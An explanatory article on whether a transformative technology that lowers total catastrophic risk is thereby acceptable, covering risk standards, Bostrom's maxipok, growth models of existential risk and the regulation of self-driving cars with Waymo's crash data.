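# Is lowering catastrophic risk enough to justify a transformative technology? The debate over acceptable risk

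## What does it mean to say that a technology lowers catastrophic risk?

Acceptable risk is the amount of danger that people will bear, or that a regulator permits, in exchange for some benefit. The idea is harder to apply to a transformative technology, one that would change how a whole society lives and which dangers it faces, than to ordinary hazards such as factory machinery or surgery. A transformative technology may create its own risk of catastrophe but reduce the risk from other sources by more, making the world safer overall. Philosophers, economists and safety regulators disagree about whether that is reason enough to accept it. The question has arisen over self-driving cars, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space) and advanced artificial intelligence.

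*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes its decisions, puts a person's risk of dying from electricity at around one in a million per year. But electricity also heats homes and runs life-support machines, and HSE judged that it saves many more lives than it takes. A technology can therefore kill people every year and still make the average life safer. Whether something similar is true of catastrophes depends on what counts as a catastrophe and what the technology is compared with.

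### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a civilisation or a large part of humanity, though definitions vary a little. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the academic literature, gives a common definition as the risk that a significant fraction of all humans die, or that well-being falls significantly across the globe. The United States Congress wrote a looser definition into law in 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the term covers the risk of any event that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale.

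Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, described the size of any risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. An existential risk has global scope and terminal intensity, meaning it would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. Bostrom called a global disaster "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it, but added that endurable does not mean acceptable. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable in this sense. The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly, as the risk of human extinction, which excludes a permanent global dictatorship that could be an existential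 catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.

The probability in these definitions is a judgement based on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not yet rule it out.

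### Danger that builds up and danger that comes once

Background risk, which Bostrom calls "state risk", is danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. The EA Forum topic entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example that if nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls "step risk", is the one-off danger of introducing a technology. It does not generally grow with the time the transition takes, so there is no default reason to hurry the transition or draw it out.

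Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to surgery for advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and that risk accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk of death over a few hours, but if the patient survives, the daily risk falls. The same comparison fits any technology that is risky to introduce and protective afterwards.

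A technology lowers catastrophic risk if total risk with it is below some baseline, the level of risk used for comparison. Total risk is the chance of catastrophe from all sources over a stated period, including the technology itself.

People who agree on every fact about a technology can disagree about whether it lowers catastrophic risk because they compare it with different baselines. Bostrom rejects perfect safety as a baseline because the choice is "between different risky trajectories". *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a similar complaint about a growing economics literature, where models of dangerous technology assume that a society which stops developing is perfectly safe. Such a society is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists. The baseline could instead be today's level of danger, the level a safer alternative would achieve,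 or the level to expect in future if the technology never arrives. That last level may be higher than today's; Bostrom thinks existential risk will probably rise as other powerful technologies appear.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a civilisation faces a background risk of catastrophe of 0.2% a year. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.998 in a single year and 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82, over a century, so the total risk over the century is about 18%. These figures are made up, and how anyone could know the real ones is a hard question.

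Now suppose that introducing a new technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't cause one, the background risk falls to 0.05% a year, including any lasting danger from the technology itself. The chance of a century without catastrophe is then 0.95 × 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, so the total risk over the century is about 10%.

In this example, the technology nearly halves the risk of catastrophe over the century, but its introduction is also by far the century's most dangerous event. In that year, the chance of catastrophe is about twenty-five times what it would have been otherwise. So it is true both that the technology could destroy us and that it makes us safer.

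*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an earlier version of the economists' paper, plots the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, as a curve. The chance of surviving a period is e^(−A), where A is the area under the curve. In the invented example, A over the century is 0.20 without the technology and about 0.10 with it. Introducing the technology causes a brief spike in the hazard rate with an area of about 0.05, and the lower background risk adds another 0.05. The paper points out that people living through such a rise may believe their civilisation's chances have worsened when, in the model, they have improved.

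With the same background figures, the one-off risk could be a good deal larger, almost 14%, before total risk over the century reached 18% and the advantage disappeared.

### Three standards for accepting it

Under the **comparative standard**, a technology is acceptable if total risk with it is lower than the baseline. If the baseline is the century without the technology, the example passes because its total risk of 10% is below the baseline's 18%. It would still pass, though only narrowly, with a one-off risk of 13%. It also passes even if waiting a few years would have made the introduction safer, unless the baseline includes that option.

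A **fixed limit** is a level of risk, set in advance, above which an activity is not allowed whatever the baseline. HSE traces limits of this kind to the idea that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A risk that is above the limit and that nobody can bring down is unacceptable "whatever the benefits". In the example, the result depends on where the limit is set and what it applies to. If no single technology may bring more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, the technology is ruled out at 5%, even though it would cut total risk from 18% to 10%. This is awkward, because the rule leaves people facing the larger risk. A defender of the limit can answer that imposing a danger on people is morally different from failing to remove one.

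The **balancing standard** makes a technology acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The example does not give enough information to apply this standard, because it assigns no value to the catastrophe and mentions no other effects. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units. The fall in total risk is then worth about 8.5 units, and the technology passes if it has no other effects. It fails if the lower background risk depends on permanent surveillance of the whole population, and that surveillance counts as a loss of 10 units. If the one-off risk were instead 20%, total risk over the century would be about 24%, which is higher than without the technology and adds about 6 units of expected loss. The technology would still pass if it also brought medical advances worth 10 units.

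Bostrom's simplest model is a balancing test of this sort. It compares how many quality-adjusted years of life people alive now can expect to have left with and without superintelligence. HSE objects to relying on such weighing alone because it sets no upper limit on risk.

### Necessary and sufficient

People can use the comparative standard to make two different claims. The first is that lower total risk is *necessary*, meaning that a society should accept a technology only if total risk falls. The second is that lower total risk is *sufficient*, meaning that if total risk falls, nothing more is needed to justify accepting the technology. The standard as stated above makes only the second claim, but people easily confuse "if" with "only if" when they argue.

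Taken strictly, the claim that a technology must lower total catastrophic risk to be justified is hard to believe. It would rule out a cure for cancer that had a one-in-a-billion chance of setting off a catastrophe and no protective effect against other catastrophes, because the cure would raise total risk very slightly. Anyone who uses the balancing standard will therefore reject necessity, and will also reject sufficiency because of cases like the surveillance one. A supporter of fixed limits must reject sufficiency, since a technology can lower total risk and still exceed the limit, but need not take a side on necessity. One can also consistently hold that lowering total risk is necessary but not sufficient, and require other things as well, such as the consent of the people exposed.

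The difference affects what a piece of evidence can prove. Suppose a critic argues that the technology in the example makes the world more dangerous, and a defender shows that total risk falls from 18% to 10%. This refutes the critic's argument, but the defender still needs a further premise to get from "safer than before" to "acceptable", and most of the dispute is about that premise.

### What to fix before comparing

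The result of any comparison depends on the period. Here is the same invented technology over four of them:

| Period | Total risk without the technology | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 30 years | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 100 years | 18.1% | 9.6% |

The technology takes about 34 years to prevent as much risk as its introduction adds. The U.S. Code requires the government to report expert estimates of cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and an official who used that period would conclude that the technology makes things worse. A risk percentage also means little without its period. A 10% risk per century is about 0.1% a year, while a 10% risk per year makes a catastrophe within the century almost certain. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad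 argues that estimates of the value of preventing existential catastrophes are often far too high, partly because they use cumulative risk where they should use the risk in a particular period, and partly because they ignore background risk.

The kinds of harm matter just as much. Suppose that only one in ten of the background catastrophes would be existential and the rest would be wars or pandemics from which humanity would recover, while a failed introduction of the technology would mean extinction. Catastrophic risk over the century still falls from 18% to 10%, but existential risk rises from about 2% to about 5.5%. It is also unclear exactly what counts as existential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and notes a difficulty with those that depend on how things actually turn out. If a totalitarian regime took over the world, nobody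 could be certain at the time that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because nobody could be certain that the regime would last.

The assessment also depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, and not all of them have a century left to live. For someone with fifteen years left, the chance of a catastrophe in their lifetime would rise from 3% to nearly 6%. For a newborn with eighty years ahead, it would fall from 15% to 9%. These figures leave out any other benefit, and a technology that also cured the diseases of old age could still be in the older person's interest. An impersonal view also counts people who might come to exist, over a future much longer than a century. The harm of extinction would then include the loss of all those possible lives, and the rise from 2% to 5.5% could matter more than the fall from 18% to 10%.

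## Why might a lower total risk be enough?

Someone who argues that a technology is acceptable because it lowers total risk can start by pointing out that refusing it is also a choice, and that people may die as a result. If a catastrophe in the invented example would kill a billion people, refusing the technology means about 181 million expected deaths over the century, and accepting it means about 96 million.

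The next premise is that a danger matters equally whatever its source. A person who dies in a nuclear war loses as much as a person who dies because a new technology failed. If that is right, anyone who refuses the technology accepts 85 million more expected deaths and should be able to say what justifies them. The same reasoning, on a smaller scale, supports allowing self-driving cars as soon as they are safer than human drivers.

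The conclusion also depends on the premise that no other difference between the two options would change the answer, which supporters often leave unstated.

Regulators have long known that avoiding one danger can mean accepting another. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected case studies in which American efforts to protect health and the environment created new risks. Banning a dangerous chemical, for example, can lead people to use a riskier substitute. The book also covers choices as ordinary as eating fish and licensing elderly drivers. Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to consider all the risks together instead of one at a time. On this approach, a ban on a transformative technology is a safety measure with the side effect of leaving in place the background risk that the technology would have removed.

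Some environmentalists distrusted even counting the risks. Esty's review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, describes how the head of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency dropped risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly because environmental groups thought that risk analysis held regulation back. This practical worry doesn't refute the basic point that a regulator who ignores the risks of a ban can make people less safe. But a regulator can count every risk without letting the total settle the matter.

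### Is the reluctance just status quo bias?

People may reject a safer future only because it is unfamiliar. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% preferred their own service and 5.7% preferred the other group's. In the second, 58.3% preferred their own and 5.8% preferred the other group's.

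Bostrom and Ord propose a test for anyone who thinks that changing some quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad. If that person thinks changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. Few possible levels can be better than all their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

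The test needs some adapting here, because nobody thinks that raising and lowering catastrophic risk would both be bad. We can instead reverse the default by supposing that the society in the example has already committed to the technology and someone proposes cancelling it. Cancellation would remove the one-off danger of 5% but raise total risk over the century from 10% to 18%. Someone who would vote against both cancelling the technology and introducing it from scratch seems to favour whatever is already under way.

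Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs of a transition can justify keeping things as they are, as they may for the United States in switching to the metric system. To separate those costs from the value of the result, they imagine that a poison in the water supply dulls everyone's mind and that gene therapy makes up the loss. Years later the poison disappears, leaving people cleverer than before. Nobody would put the poison back, so the higher intelligence must be good. A similar story could show that the world is better after a protective technology arrives, but not that getting there was worth a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is what people disagree about.

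Bostrom and Ord also note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and a transformative technology is one. They consider only whether the consequences would be good, leaving open that morality might forbid some ways of producing them. So the test can reveal when people are merely attached to the present, but it cannot establish that only total risk matters.

### When standing still is dangerous

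The net-risk argument is stronger if refusing the technology would prolong today's danger. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to want to spend much on safety. On this view, faster growth would raise risk at first but end the dangerous period sooner.

In the simplest model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner later built, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If A is that level, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and v the speed of progress, cumulative risk is the integral of δ(A)/v over all the levels that civilisation passes through. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk there. Stopping means staying at one level for ever, where any constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain.

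In this model, a higher peak in the hazard curve gives more reason to get past it quickly. The argument therefore holds however high the peak is, although a commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that it fails if the peak is high enough.

All this assumes that the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, fast enough to keep the total finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate then rises at first and later declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists find in pollution.

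In the model, the hazard rate is a constant times A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society doesn't sacrifice for safety. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how well sacrifices work. Survival without a collapse in consumption is possible only if β exceeds α, so that a society that spent all its new income on safety would become safer. The value of extra consumption must also fall quickly enough as wealth grows. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a parameter γ, which must be above 1 for long-run survival to be possible in the model. The paper uses 1.5, a standard estimate.

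In their simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden leap that brings all technology forward by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and the gain comes late. On the same figures, the leap increases the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years from about 1.1% to 1.3%.

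The result also depends on safety keeping pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a schedule that doesn't depend on how fast other technologies advance. In that case, accelerating the dangerous technologies can make catastrophe certain when survival had been possible.

In recent models of AI development, a long pause does not have to make catastrophe certain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides the danger from AI into background and transition risk. Going more slowly means spending more months at each level of capability, which adds background risk but leaves more time for safety research. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause stops transition risk altogether, and background risk falls as safety knowledge grows. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about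 36% of what it would have been. If research kept up that rate, even an endless pause would add only about a year's worth of the initial hazard. These figures are based on judgements about AI risk rather than measurements, and AI safety research would do little to prevent a nuclear war.

Transition risk also weakens the case for speed. If every new technology carries a fixed one-off danger, introducing them sooner changes when the danger comes but not its size, and stopping avoids the danger from later ones. If introducing many at once is disproportionately dangerous, speed increases the risk. There may then be a best speed, beyond which faster growth adds to total risk. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that this speed is above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026), and their abstract adds that it "may easily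 be high".

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that governments will respond sensibly to danger. In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic objected that countries, however rich, will spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Firms may behave similarly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. When the market is large enough, the companies in the model race even though the expected value of succeeding is negative.

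The growth argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that refusing a technology is safe, but it only weakly supports accepting any particular one. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* concluded that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." The model does not support that conclusion, because its main result is about speeding up every technology together. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, encouraging vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce risk more than speeding up all research.

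### Maxipok

Bostrom proposes that, as a rule of thumb, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This rule, which he calls "maxipok", seems to make risk decisive. His reasoning is that the future could contain so many lives that even slightly improving humanity's chance of reaching it would outweigh almost anything else.

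Maxipok differs from the comparative standard because it counts only existential risk. A technology that lowers catastrophic risk but raises existential risk, as in the earlier variant where failure meant extinction, passes the comparative standard but fails maxipok. But if existential risk falls, maxipok gives almost no weight to the technology's other effects.

The comparison then depends heavily on how existential catastrophe is defined. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's definition includes a permanent halt to technological progress, even if people go on to live fairly and sustainably for a billion years. On that definition, permanently refusing a transformative technology could itself be the catastrophe, and the comparison would favour acceptance before anyone had estimated a probability. A defender of the comparison can avoid this by counting only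 extinction, but would then have to leave out a permanent global dictatorship.

### Safer but worse

Bostrom's own vulnerable world hypothesis is a hard case for anyone who thinks lower risk is enough. It holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it develops much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In a thought experiment that Robin Hanson quotes in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning the materials would be hopeless, and a few people could destroy city after city, so monitoring everyone, everywhere, might be the only protection.

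Suppose that a worldwide surveillance system would lower catastrophic risk over the century from 18% to 10%, with no one-off danger. It would easily pass the comparative standard, yet many people would think it unacceptable because of what it would do to privacy, dissent and ordinary life. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom claims only a "pro tanto reason" for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. If lower risk were enough to justify a technology, no other reason could outweigh it.

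A defender might answer that such a system could help a tyrant take over permanently, so total risk would not fall. That may well be true of actual surveillance systems, but we can stipulate that the government in the example stays mild. The defender could instead count the loss of privacy as a catastrophe, but if any serious loss can be a catastrophe, the comparative standard has become the balancing standard. Or the defender could accept surveillance, which is plausible in Szilard's world, where the alternative is near-certain ruin. But sufficiency also requires accepting surveillance when it would only cut the risk from 18% to 17.9%, which is much less plausible.

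*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, uses this kind of case to argue against maxipok. In its example, terrorists can make weapons that would kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also entrench a more authoritarian and less diverse society, making the world 5% less valuable at all later times. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government.

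The paper compares the options by splitting an action's effect into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the change in expected value is:

(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

If the future has a value of 100 without a world government and 95 with one, the safety gain is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the loss from a worse future is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government is therefore worse overall by 4. It would be better only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

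Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy, and they consider three defences of it:

- *Any decent society would eventually find its way to something near the best.* They reply that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care.
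- *There is a limit to how good the future can be, and most surviving civilisations would get close to it.* Even so, they argue, there is no matching limit on how bad things can get, so futures could still vary widely.
- *The best uses of resources are vastly better than almost all others, so only a near-perfect future is worth much.* The authors are undecided about this. But different groups could divide up the available resources, and the value of the future would then depend on how much went to the groups that used them well.

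A defender has two reasonable answers, both of which appear in comments on the forum post *Against Maxipok*. One is that most permanent changes that move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. Such changes would count as existential catastrophes, so avoiding them is already part of maxipok. The commenter admits that there are exceptions, and a 5% loss is clearly one. The other answer is that MacAskill and Assadi attack a more precise principle than the one Bostrom proposed. That is a fair defence of maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can have a few counterexamples, but a single counterexample refutes the claim that lower risk is always sufficient.

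The comparative standard is harder to defend than maxipok on this point. Humanity can recover from many catastrophes, and some of the futures that follow them would clearly have value, so there is even less reason to assume that avoiding catastrophe matters more than everything else.

### Causing a danger and failing to remove one

Another objection is that, even if the calculations are correct, how much a danger matters depends on its source. Many people think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. On this view, doing harm is worse than allowing it. People who introduce a technology that then destroys a civilisation have killed its members, whereas people who refuse the technology and later die in a pandemic it would have prevented have not killed anyone.

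Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes, can reply that this is another bias. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for preferring a harm that results from doing nothing to a smaller harm that results from acting. Bostrom and Ord mention it as a possible cause of some apparent status quo bias. However, the bias they describe appears even where presumably no moral rule against acting applies. People may make this mistake in those cases even if such rules do exist in others.

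A better reply is that the surgeon's victim gets nothing from the operation, whereas everyone exposed to the technology also gets some protection from it. They are more like patients having risky surgery, a comparison Bostrom uses for superintelligence. But patients normally agree to their operations, and some of the people exposed to the technology, such as those with only a few years left to live, would face more danger for the benefit of younger people. The comparison also leaves open whether they have a right not to be exposed.

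It is also not always clear who is merely allowing a danger. A government with a nuclear arsenal causes part of the background risk, so it can't call itself a bystander if it refuses a technology that would make nuclear war less likely.

The distinction between causing and allowing a catastrophe also can't work as an absolute ban on causing danger, since almost any new activity adds some tiny chance of disaster. It is more plausible that causing a catastrophe counts for more than failing to prevent one. In the invented example, accepting the technology means a 5% chance of a catastrophe that its developers cause and a 4.6% chance of one that they fail to prevent. Refusing it means an 18.1% chance of one that they fail to prevent. If a caused catastrophe counts for w times as much as an allowed one, accepting is better as long as 5w + 4.6 is less than 18.1, or w is below 2.7. Someone would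 therefore accept the technology if they thought causing a catastrophe was twice as bad as allowing one, but not if they thought it was three times as bad.

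## How has the test worked for self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars could prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but they would also cause some. They are a rare case in which public bodies have written a comparative standard and anyone can check whether the technology meets it.

### The German and European rules

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission produced twenty rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). Under rule 2, licensing automated cars is "not justifiable unless" they promise to do less harm than human drivers, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Engineers now call this test "positive risk balance".

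The word "unless" makes lower harm necessary. Under rule 3, technologically unavoidable risks are no reason to keep automated cars off the road "if the balance of risks is fundamentally positive". This answers only the objection that the cars will still sometimes kill people, and it covers only risks that engineers can't remove. Rule 3 therefore doesn't make lower harm sufficient, though someone could read it that way. A manufacturer that sold cars with a braking fault it could have fixed couldn't appeal to the rule, even if those cars were safer than human drivers.

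Other rules add conditions. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't (rule 9), and automated driving is justifiable only if hacking could not do enough harm to lastingly destroy confidence in road transport (rule 14). The Commission also considered a centrally controlled road network that tracked every vehicle, and concluded that greater safety and convenience could not justify the loss of freedom. So it treated lower harm as necessary but not sufficient, and it left open how much safer than human drivers the cars would have to be.

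A group of 14 experts appointed by the European Commission proposed a more detailed test in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020). The cars must not increase physical harm overall, and no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, may face more risk from them than from conventional driving. Less congestion or cleaner air can't make up for more injuries, so the group rejected the balancing standard. Each new model or software update also has to pass on its own, so a manufacturer can't offset a dangerous update with several safe ones.

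Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote the researcher Noah Goodall's remark that a car which kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. Such a car would pass a test that compares only total deaths, but it would fail the European test because of the condition about categories.

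The European group went further and suggested using the cars to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, automated cars might slow down near them or leave them more room, as long as total harm to other road users does not rise above its present level.

The European test is more lenient than the German rule in one respect, because it requires only that harm doesn't increase, whereas the German rule requires a reduction. A car that is exactly as dangerous as a human driver but lets blind people travel alone would fail the German rule but could pass the European test.

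### The cost of waiting

A regulator who accepts either rule still has to decide whether to require a bigger margin of safety. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how that decision would affect road deaths in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They compared allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions they explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

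RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators require the cars to be nearly perfect, which delays them until 2040. Buyers adopt them faster, and they account for 80% of driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

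Early release does better for two reasons. People replace their cars slowly, so after a later start, more people are still doing their own driving decades afterwards. Kalra and Groves also assumed that automated cars learn largely from driving, so keeping them off the road delays their improvement. They found that waiting could be roughly harmless if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, but thought this implausible.

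The results are only as reliable as such assumptions. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that users enter their own figures for how fast automated cars will improve, how many people will buy them, how safe ordinary cars will be, and any change in how much people drive. The model then calculates deaths with and without automated cars. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017), called the analysis "deeply speculative", partly because experts had not agreed on how to compare the cars with human drivers.

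Kalra did not conclude that 10% was the right threshold. A backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry and cost more lives than any other outcome, so she thought that the answer probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Her husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, Nuro; RAND disclosed this and stated that it had no influence on the work.)

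Both RAND policies keep a car off the market until it is safer than a human driver. A harder case is a car that is more dangerous than a human driver at first but becomes much safer because companies release it early. Total deaths over fifty years could still fall, as total risk over the century does in the invented example. Koopman and Widen object that releasing the car early would put present road users at greater risk for the sake of future ones.

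The German Commission would also have refused such a car. Read alone, Rule 2 could refer to long-term harm, but elsewhere the Commission wrote that companies may not deploy automated driving functions "unless they are statistically safer than human drivers". This standard is stricter than comparing total risk over a long period.

### Waymo's record

By far the fullest evidence comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

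| Type of crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

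Chance could account for only a small part of these differences. If we treat the human figures as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%, which is wide because it is based on only three crashes. For crashes with any injury, the interval is about 79% to 85%. Some narrower comparisons remain uncertain. For instance, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, while human drivers would have had 13, but the difference is not statistically significant.

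The results have also been stable. In a peer-reviewed paper covering its first 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. The data come from Waymo itself, but the company has to report its crashes to federal regulators, and it publishes the figures so that other researchers can repeat the calculations.

The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of how far people drive. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, so that comparison probably understates the advantage of its cars. But the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.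 Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

Nobody can yet draw firm conclusions about deaths. Waymo doesn't report them separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Koopman and Widen put the American average at about one death per 74 million miles, a rate that would produce three or four deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. With numbers that small, one bad crash could change the result. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that showing a car to be reliable on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The "serious injury or death" category includes deaths, but a 95% fall in the whole category does not imply that deaths fell by 95%.

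Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations only replayed crashes that people had, so they can't reveal any that only a machine would have.

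The record doesn't show whether Waymo passes the European test either, because that test applies to each software update. Waymo pools the data from all its versions, since splitting the miles among them would make each comparison less certain. A company that updates its software often may never drive far enough on one version to prove from crash statistics that the version is safe. Waymo therefore relies on other tests before each release, and states that its crash figures are not meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough".

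A lower crash rate per mile also does not always mean lower total risk. If a robotaxi replaces a trip in an ordinary car, injuries should fall. If it replaces a train journey, or a trip nobody would otherwise have taken, it adds some risk. By Waymo's figures, though, robotaxis could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose, and the company considers such a large increase in traffic unrealistic.

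These results weaken part of RAND's argument. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo reduced injury crashes by 82% after driving less than 0.01% of that distance. So Waymo has to some extent achieved the rapid improvement without widespread deployment that Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Its cars did learn partly by carrying passengers on public streets, and a car sold to the public would have to handle far more places. But driving in a few cities was enough to far exceed the 10% threshold. The rest of RAND's argument still holds, because once the cars are this much safer, every year of delay exposes people to avoidable danger.

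### What a good average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the most sustained case against judging self-driving cars by their average risk. He and the lawyer William Widen agree with the German Commission that a positive risk balance is necessary, but call it "insufficient".

One objection to the "safer than a human driver" test is that it means little until someone specifies the driver, the car and the road. According to Koopman (2024), a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old, and the death rate per mile is 3.4 times higher in some American states than in others. Alcohol or drugs play a part in 28% of road deaths. A company could therefore make its cars look good by testing them in fair weather on easy roads and comparing them with all human driving.

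Differences in safety equipment can also make comparisons with human drivers misleading. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of human drivers, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver makes each car more dangerous, but the emergency braking more than compensates. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". Something similar may have happened with an early driver-assistance feature. Cars crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than off, but still crashed much less often than the average American car.

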